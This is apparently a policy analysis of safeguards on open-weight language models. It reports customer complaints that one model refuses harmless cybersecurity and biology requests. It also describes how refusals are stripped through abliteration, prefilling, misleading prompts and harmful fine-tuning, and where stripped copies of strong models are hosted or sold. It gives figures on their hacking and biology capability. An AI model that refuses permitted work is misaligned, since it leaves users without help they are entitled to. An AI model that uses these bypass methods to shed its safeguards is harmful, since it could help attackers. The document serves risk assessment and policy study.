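The RMU model also shows why a safeguard's effect before an attack is a poor guide to its strength. It started out far worse than any filtered model at predicting medical text but made up most of the difference within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

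This experiment complements *Deep Ignorance* because here the attacks succeeded. The data cost nothing because it came from a public collection of medical papers, although medicine is much better documented than weapons development. The experiment also gives some support to the worry about larger models, because as the models grew, attackers needed fewer tokens for recovery, as a share of pretraining, against both filtering and RMU. The share fell more steeply for RMU, so filtering improves relative to unlearning as models grow.

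Developers can't save money by filtering late. When Rathi and Radford started the filter 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective, measured by slowdown, than filtering from the start. A developer with a partly trained model would therefore have to start over with filtered data to get the full effect, so $D$ would again include most of the cost of a new training run.

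### How resistant safeguards did in later tests

Tamper-resistant safeguards have done worse when other teams tested them. O'Brien and colleagues cite evaluations of one such safeguard, TAR, by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues. Both teams found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Hossain and colleagues measured that damage. Before any attack, the published TAR version of Llama 3 8B scored about 18% on their general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers. In return, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer would lose much of the model's usefulness for a modest gain in safety.

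They then applied seven defences to each of three models and attacked the resulting models. No defence withstood every attack. Two defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly chance level, but the models still became harmful after tampering.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful examples. With careful tuning, a defence called Booster reduced a model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help against accidental damage, or against someone trying to slip harmful examples past a company that sells fine-tuning. But an attacker who has the weights can use more steps and more harmful examples, and against the stronger attack every tuned defence left the model with a score of 0.82 or higher.

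Attackers may not need fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, a "self-destructing" safeguard that is meant to make any harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They used two attacks that involve no training, abliteration and prefilling (starting the model's reply for it). Abliteration was much stronger than prefilling on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer before and after abliteration, on two standard sets of prompts.

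| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% |

SEAM is designed to penalize training, so an attack without training gets around most of it. TAR did better, but the exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives TAR's result on a third set of prompts, HarmBench, as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

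The table's success rates also favor the attacker, because a prompt counts as a success if any of 96 edits produced a harmful answer. With only the single best edit, chosen in advance, SEAM still gave harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails prompts, but TAR did so for only 6%, hardly more than before the attack. With ten edits chosen in advance, the attacks reached on average 85% of the success rate they had with all 96. Trying ten edits adds little work, because none of them requires training.

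As a fix, Kuo and colleagues also propose adding abliteration to the attacks that the developer rehearses during training. This lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%. With such safeguards, the developer usually pays for more training to block one more attack, and the attacker then looks for another that the training left out.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, extends this kind of test to a model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and also covers an ordinary Qwen model and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Manipulating the models' instructions and replies, or suppressing their refusals internally, substantially increased the rate of harmful answers.

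That result doesn't count against pretraining safeguards in general, because the tests measured willingness to answer, not the knowledge that filtering removes. Hossain and colleagues likewise tested only safeguards that rely on refusals and left knowledge filtering for future work. The strongest evidence for filtering therefore still comes from the teams that built the filters, who tested them on models far smaller than the ones an attacker would choose.

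## Which open models can be used without any tampering?

An attacker can skip tampering by downloading a model that never learned to refuse, one that refuses very little, or a copy that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards. The stripped copies matter most because, by late 2026, they include versions of some of the strongest open models. For hacking, the best stripped copy is nearly as capable as the best open model, because it is a version of that same model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

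### Base models

Some developers publish base versions alongside their assistants, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2 in 2025 and DeepSeek with V3.1. A base model has most of the finished assistant's knowledge and no refusals to remove, but a user who wants it to behave like an assistant has to fine-tune it first, which can be done with entirely harmless examples.

The larger drawback of using a base model is that developers now teach models a great deal after pretraining. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. The card describes this ability as emergent, but according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities.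 Either way, someone who started from the base model would get none of the improvement.

An attacker who wants facts can reasonably use a base model as a substitute, but base models are a poor choice for carrying out long tasks with software tools. Evaluators usually test the assistant version, so it is hard to judge how much worse base models are at these tasks.

### Models with weak refusal training

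In 2023, the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B and acknowledged that the instruction-following version had no moderation mechanisms. Large developers now usually include some refusal training, but how much it blocks depends on what the user asks and how they word it.

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 accepts some hacking requests without any tampering. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers first gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks that required building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for part of the Chrome browser, and it refused none of them. Security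 researchers do the same work for legitimate reasons, so a developer can't block it without losing those users. But an attacker who doesn't mention the purpose can get the help without tampering or a jailbreak.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI's safety tests also covered DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The biology test measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, so the answers may have been wrong.

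GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private. The phrase is somewhat too strong, because GLM-5.3 refuses direct harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But its refusals are easy to bypass. A misleading prompt got past them 64% of the time and prefilling 92% of the time, while neither worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

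The security firm Irregular had similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in the firm's simulated attacks on computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The best-known figures for DeepSeek are older, from CAISI's September 2025 tests of three of its models. The DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The testers used public jailbreaks, so the figures don't measure how often the models refuse a plain request, though people sometimes quote them as refusal rates.

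| Model | Tester and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025, in TechRepublic | Harmful requests with public jailbreaks | Complied with 95–100% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | 10 exploit-building tasks | Refused none |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Harmful requests with a misleading prompt | Complied with 64% |
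| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, October 2026, in The Straits Times | Simulated network attacks | Refused none |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but Young's refusal rates before editing are still the best comparison for plain requests. The older Mistral Small had the lowest rate, answering almost half of his harmful prompts.

All these figures understate what an attacker can get, because anyone who hosts the model can also remove the refusals. CAISI notes this about its own results. Weak refusal training mainly helps people who can't or don't want to remove refusals themselves.

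### Copies that someone else has stripped

Most of those people can now download a stripped copy. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models when NPR counted them in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that by July more than 6,500 models were labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The second count covers more labels, so the difference between May and July is weak evidence of growth.

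Heretic's author, Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads in total, The Irish Times reports. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. These are his own figures, and far fewer than 13 million people could account for the downloads, since one person can download many models or the same one several times.

The number of models also overstates an attacker's choice, because uploaders often publish several compressed versions of one model, and many of the originals are old or small. The minimum-cost rule depends on whether there is a good copy of a model that meets the attacker's capability threshold. Such a copy probably exists for hacking. Stokel-Walker found stripped versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face in November 2026. The uploader of one GLM-5.3 copy claims that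 it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

That claim is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers got a similar result when they removed GLM-5.3's safeguards themselves. The edited model refused 6% of harmful requests and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, refused 14%, according to Tom's Hardware. Stokel-Walker writes that the edited model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The two accounts may describe different prompts, but both report few or no refusals.

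A user still has to find out which copies work, because uploaders report their own results and the earlier attempt to reproduce Heretic's advertised refusal rate on one Qwen model failed badly. Running files from an anonymous uploader also carries some risk. Someone with a bit of technical skill may find it easier to strip the original for a few dollars than to check several copies.

### Paying for access to a stripped model

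On 31 August 2026, Abliteration, a company in Palo Alto, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Customers can use it through a web browser or connect it to their own software, according to SC Media. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* also offers stripped GLM-5.3, from multiple providers through a single account.

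On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, Axios reported. If it kept to that schedule, a stripped version was on sale about three days after the weights came out. Whatever Z.ai did to the refusals during the delay therefore gave very little protection. The delay may still have been useful, because selected security partners had access during those two weeks and could look for flaws to fix.

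A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that the company's models won't write about the sexual abuse of children or about self-harm. Customers can add their own restrictions, and the company says it is working on preventing violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media.

An attacker who buys access takes on some risk of detection that running a model privately would avoid. On its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company advertises that it keeps no inputs or outputs. If that is true, investigators would find little, though a payment may leave a trace. A cautious attacker with money for servers would probably still prefer a private copy.

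Using the model may cost little. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash combine two known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, and cost \$20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A seller of stripped models could charge several times as much, and the work would still be cheap compared with an expert's time. But security researchers supervised the model, and a novice might not have got the same result with 20 minutes of attention.

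### What hosting platforms remove

Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 it removed a stripped GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the same uploader still offered a stripped GLM-5.3 without those words in its name, although users had to accept conditions to download it. Other people's models that openly advertised hacking stayed up, including one whose creators claim to have tested it on making ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the rest.

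The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what somebody designed a model for, and a copy labelled "unrestricted" can do the same things as one labelled for attacks. If Hugging Face removes only the copies labelled for attacks, uploaders can change the label and attackers can still download them. Removing every stripped model would also take them away from people with legitimate uses.

Enforcement is incomplete even where the rule is clear. Hugging Face forbids sexual images made without consent, and it removed some tools for making fake nude pictures of real people after press investigations. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified many still there. The non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the image programs it examined on Hugging Face's own servers moderated their output at all, according to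 Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. These tools differ from stripped language models, but these findings suggest that a stricter written policy wouldn't be enough.

GitHub, which hosts the Heretic program, bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code is useful to security researchers and students. WXXI News reports that Weidmann told NPR he was working to keep his tool available in case platforms take down stripped models.

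Even if Hugging Face removed every stripped model, a determined attacker could therefore still get one in other ways, including by making it. Removal would do more to stop casual users. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals can strip a model themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter.

### How much capability does the user give up?

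An attacker who uses a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 loses any abilities that the editing damaged. Anthropic's altered version could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari, and other stripped models have lost only a few points on standard tests.

In September 2026, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model so far, so the best stripped model and the best open one are the same apart from the damage from stripping. The larger gap is between open models and the best closed ones. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own harder test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos in 6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

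Other evidence puts GLM-5.3 further behind. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. NIST estimates the lag behind the leading American systems at around four months, according to The Straits Times. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

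The comparison would look different if the best open model had a safeguard that attackers could not remove. They would have to use the next best one, and how much they lost would depend on what they wanted to do:

- For building exploits, they could lose a lot. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved none of the tasks on Anthropic's harder test. On ExploitBench, CAISI gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to NIST, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.
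- For scientific questions, they would lose almost nothing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.4%, as CAISI reports. On olympiad-style science problems, the scores were 74.5% and 73.5%. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

These science tests don't measure help with weapons. They do suggest that a model with strong safeguards has many close substitutes for ordinary scientific knowledge but few for the newest hacking skills, at least in the first months after its release.

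Hardware may limit an attacker more than the editing does. Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed. GLM-5.3-Flash is easier to run. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At eight bits per parameter, it takes up 320 GB and fits on three H200s, which would cost about \$12 an hour at the rate assumed earlier.

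OpenAI's gpt-oss is easier still to run, because its larger version fits on a single data-centre GPU. It is also one of the few well-known open models whose developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data. But it dates from August 2025 and is much weaker than GLM-5.3. An attacker who has the hardware for a stronger model has little reason to break gpt-oss.

Licences make almost no difference. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, as SemiAnalysis notes, and GLM-5.3-Flash has the same one. Both this licence and the Apache licence on gpt-oss let anyone change the model and sell the result. A restrictive licence could discourage a registered company from selling stripped copies, but a criminal would ignore it.

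### Why people want models that don't refuse

Some users want these models because the safeguards on other models get in their way. Wright reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Security testers want to reproduce what an attacker would do, and a model that stops halfway is no use for that. Abliteration's co-founder told TechCrunch that the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media. Police might use such models to simulate terrorist attacks, and Schwartz, the head of Alice, says the models can help to catch criminals.

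Weidmann's argument is more political. He objects to a small number of companies deciding what an AI model may discuss, and he told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". The concern is serious, but it is a better argument for releasing a model that discusses extremist politics freely than for releasing one that helps with a nerve agent. Abliteration usually removes both kinds of refusal together.

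The documented harms are mostly anecdotes, because nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computer. WXXI News reports that one person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a crime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE, worries more about the encouragement users get from these models than about the information. Some of the stripped models he tested gave cheerful responses to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

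The benefits are no better documented. SC Media reports that some security companies find stripped models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model. Professional testers could also use registered access, which OpenAI and Anthropic already require for the models they consider most capable of exploiting software. That would meet many of the testers' needs without giving the same model to everyone, but it would exclude independent researchers the companies don't approve and anyone whose work has to stay on a private machine. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host abliterated models.

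## Do older and smaller open models already have the dangerous capability?

Open models already in circulation have some of the capabilities people worry about. They answer specialised biology questions well, and since July 2026 at least one has been able to break into a small, weakly defended computer network on its own. There is no good evidence that older models can guide a novice through the laboratory work needed to make a virus, and nobody seems to have reported an open model breaking into a well-defended network. A safeguard on a new model can only help prevent misuse that older models don't already make possible.

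### Why the threshold decides the answer

Let $K$ be the capability of the best open model that an attacker can already use without effective safeguards, and $k$ the capability of a new model. Even a safeguard that nobody could remove would block only the purposes whose capability threshold $q$ satisfies

$$K < q \le k$$

Suppose the best older model scores 60 on some scale of dangerous capability and the new one scores 70. Someone who needs a score of 50 can use the older model, and someone who needs 80 can't use either. The new model's safeguards matter only for someone who needs more than 60 and at most 70. If the new model scored below 60, its safeguards would make no difference.

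$K$ never falls, because nobody can recall a published model. It rises when somebody releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, and it can rise when people find better ways to use an existing model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could and compared the result with what was already available. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than someone who spends a few dollars on removing refusals.

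The team trained the larger version of gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One round rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and general science scores held up. For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web while answering questions and gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with access to a terminal and a web browser.

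The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the team ran without refusals in the biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", its label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the open models | Compared with o3 |
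|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Clearly better | Worse |

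SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

The hacking results were weaker. Training raised the score on professional-level competition puzzles by less than the margin of error and left it below o3's. In five simulated networks, four of which OpenAI rated easy, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, so more hacking practice did little to fix them.

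OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This was one reason it decided to release the model.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the main bias in the comparison works against that interest. The team gave extra training to gpt-oss and not to the rival open models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The study may not have found the true worst case, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not try teaching the model the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

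OpenAI's data filter made no obvious difference to how well gpt-oss did on biology. The filter removed about half of several biology-related datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on the subject as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data was not cut in the same way. A model can still learn a lot from the half that remains, so this result is weak evidence against the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

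### Does the comparison still hold?

The narrow conclusion about gpt-oss is better supported now than in 2025, because people can now download much stronger open models. The study does not support the same conclusion about those newer models.

Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If biological skill has kept pace with overall skill, the best open models have probably passed the level OpenAI was treating as High. This inference rests on general tests, and nobody seems to have published an equally thorough worst-case study of a 2026 open model.

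The argument OpenAI used for gpt-oss also gets weaker each time a developer repeats it. If ten open models in a row each score three points more than the last, $K$ rises by 30 points, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little. OpenAI's researchers raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

Not every release raises $K$ by much. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

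### Biology scores and what they leave out

The best open models of 2026 score nearly as well as the closed ones on written science questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond fell within the range of three leading American models, 90.9% to 95.5%, but it trailed them by 4.5 to 8.5 points on olympiad problems. Both tests cover physics and chemistry as well as biology.

Steph Guerra, whose team at the research organisation RAND tested several open models for biosecurity risks, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that their capabilities are "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes giving several models the same literature question about preparing clinical samples and having an expert colleague grade the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85%, and Anthropic's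 Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test used one harmless question and one grader, so it can illustrate the small gap between open and frontier models but can't measure it.

Closed models may not be widening their lead over open models in biology either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. But if the earlier models already scored near the top of these tests, there may have been little room for higher scores.

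High test scores are weak evidence that a model would help someone make a weapon. In a multiple-choice test, an expert has already worked out what to ask, and the model only has to recognise the right answer. A novice using a model in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and judge whether the reply makes sense. Whether a model counts as above expert level also depends on the test. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the human experts' score on long answers about biological threats but did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

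To try to get closer to real work, biologists wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, and introduced errors for the models to diagnose. This is a better test than asking for facts a model could look up, but a person would still have to carry out the experiment.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with the practical work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

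The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better by some other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest decrease and a substantial increase.

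The trial was too small to detect an effect of AI reliably at such low success rates. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The main result makes a very large benefit from AI unlikely for these users and models, at least within eight weeks, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

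The reason for the small benefit is less clear. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn hand skills by watching. But the models also gave many participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If wrong answers were a large part of the problem, a more accurate model could help novices more. No trial of this kind with 2026 models seems to have been published.

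The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. It left out much of what a real project requires, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. But no safeguard on a model could have stopped the five people who finished these tasks without AI.

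The trial's participants used closed models, but the result also applies to open models after a delay. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months, so open models probably matched the trial's models between late 2025 and spring 2026. Open models from before then are unlikely to help novices more than the trial's models did.

The trial is a reasonable basis for not worrying about safeguards on older models, but it could be a reason to care about them on newer ones. If older models fall short of what a novice needs, a safeguard on the first open model that meets that need would withhold help that the older models can't give. An expert who only wants a quick answer to a technical question needs much less, and the older models are probably already good enough for that.

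### How far open models are behind in hacking

Researchers can measure hacking ability more directly, because a model can attack a simulated network without laboratory work. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro came out four to seven months after closed frontier models with similar results.

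On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. But in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking. V4-Pro is therefore probably more than seven months behind in long attacks.

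Later figures don't show the gap closing steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model, six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The American government estimates about four months for the same model, which is more worrying, but the two estimates come from different sets of tests.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the closed models improve quickly. The table compares the two groups on four tasks of increasing difficulty.

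| Task | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2 about equal, June 2026 |
| Complete "The Last Ones", a weakly defended network | Mythos Preview first, by April 2026; the best succeed in 7 of 10 attempts | Kimi K3, July 2026, in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Exploit a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine to run any code | The best succeed with 20 of 41 flaws on average | Kimi K3 with 0 of 41 |
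| Take over Zero Energy, a well-defended network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in every completed run | No result reported |

The figures for Kimi K3 come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). "The Last Ones" is a test that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has no active defenders and includes a deliberate route in, so completing it is a fairly low threshold for a network attack. An open model can now complete it, though not reliably.

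Open models are advancing quickly toward the higher capability thresholds. GLM-5.3, which came out soon after Kimi K3, could already build some complete exploits for V8, so a safeguard that held on GLM-5.3 would have provided some protection in August 2026.

Closed models have gone further. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke through Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, which has strong security controls and no planted route in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test still favoured the attacker, because no human defenders were watching and a configuration mistake gave the models easier access than AISI intended.

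OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model with similar abilities would arrive between March and June 2027. That is only a rough guide, because AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether open models would reproduce the closed models' recent jumps.

Smaller models are further from these thresholds, though there is little public evidence on them. gpt-oss did well on puzzles for high-school competitions in 2025 but failed even the easy simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues still think even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

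### How an old model can improve after its release

What a person can do with a downloaded model depends on the software around it and how long it runs, as well as on its weights. An old model can therefore cross a capability threshold that it fell short of at release, even though its weights haven't changed.

Search is the simplest example, because a model with a web browser can find facts it never learned, including ones published after its training ended. In OpenAI's study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. Search did almost nothing for hacking, where the obstacle was carrying out a long task rather than finding information. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its hacking attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

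Better instructions and tools can help models with long tasks. CAISI found that a custom prompt from Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 percent. Programs that split a job into parts and track progress could do more for a model that drifts off task. AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models without their tools "materially understates" the risk. The consultancy works on cyber defence and has a commercial reason to stress the threat, but it agrees with the government testers on this point.

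An attacker can also let a model try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated the benefit with

$$\text{chance of at least one success} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, $k$ here is the number of attempts, and $\alpha$ measures how independent the attempts are. With $p$ at 1%, a hundred fully independent attempts ($\alpha = 1$) would give a 63% chance of success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the chance is only about 10%.

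The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That could be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on a private machine, where failed attempts only use computing time. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

Low prices make repeated attempts more realistic. AISI estimated that, at the developers' July 2026 prices, a full-length run in a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

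More computing power does not always help. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. In OpenAI's biology tests, having the model answer a question several times and taking the most common answer made no difference. Repetition helps most when the attacker can easily recognise a success, as with a working exploit. A novice with ten different answers to a laboratory question may be unable to tell which is right.

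A developer who justifies a release by comparing the new model with older ones should test the older models with current tools and a realistic budget. The older models' scores from release day may be too low, which would make the new model's safeguards look more valuable than they are.

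## Do specialised scientific models make tampering with a chatbot unnecessary?

For most purposes, specialised scientific models don't make tampering with a chatbot unnecessary, because the two do different jobs. A model trained on genomes can estimate how plausible a stretch of DNA is and score thousands of mutations, which a chatbot isn't built to do, but it can't explain laboratory work such as how to grow cells. Biological AI models rarely have safeguards to remove. In the best-known exception, developers left viruses out of the training data, and researchers undid part of the effect for less than $1,000. Other public models were already better at some of the tasks this safeguard was meant to block.

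### What biological AI models do

A genome language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. It repeatedly predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence and, in doing so, picks up patterns that real genomes share. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, learned this way from the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and people. Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, and other models, such as AlphaFold, predict the shape a protein folds into.

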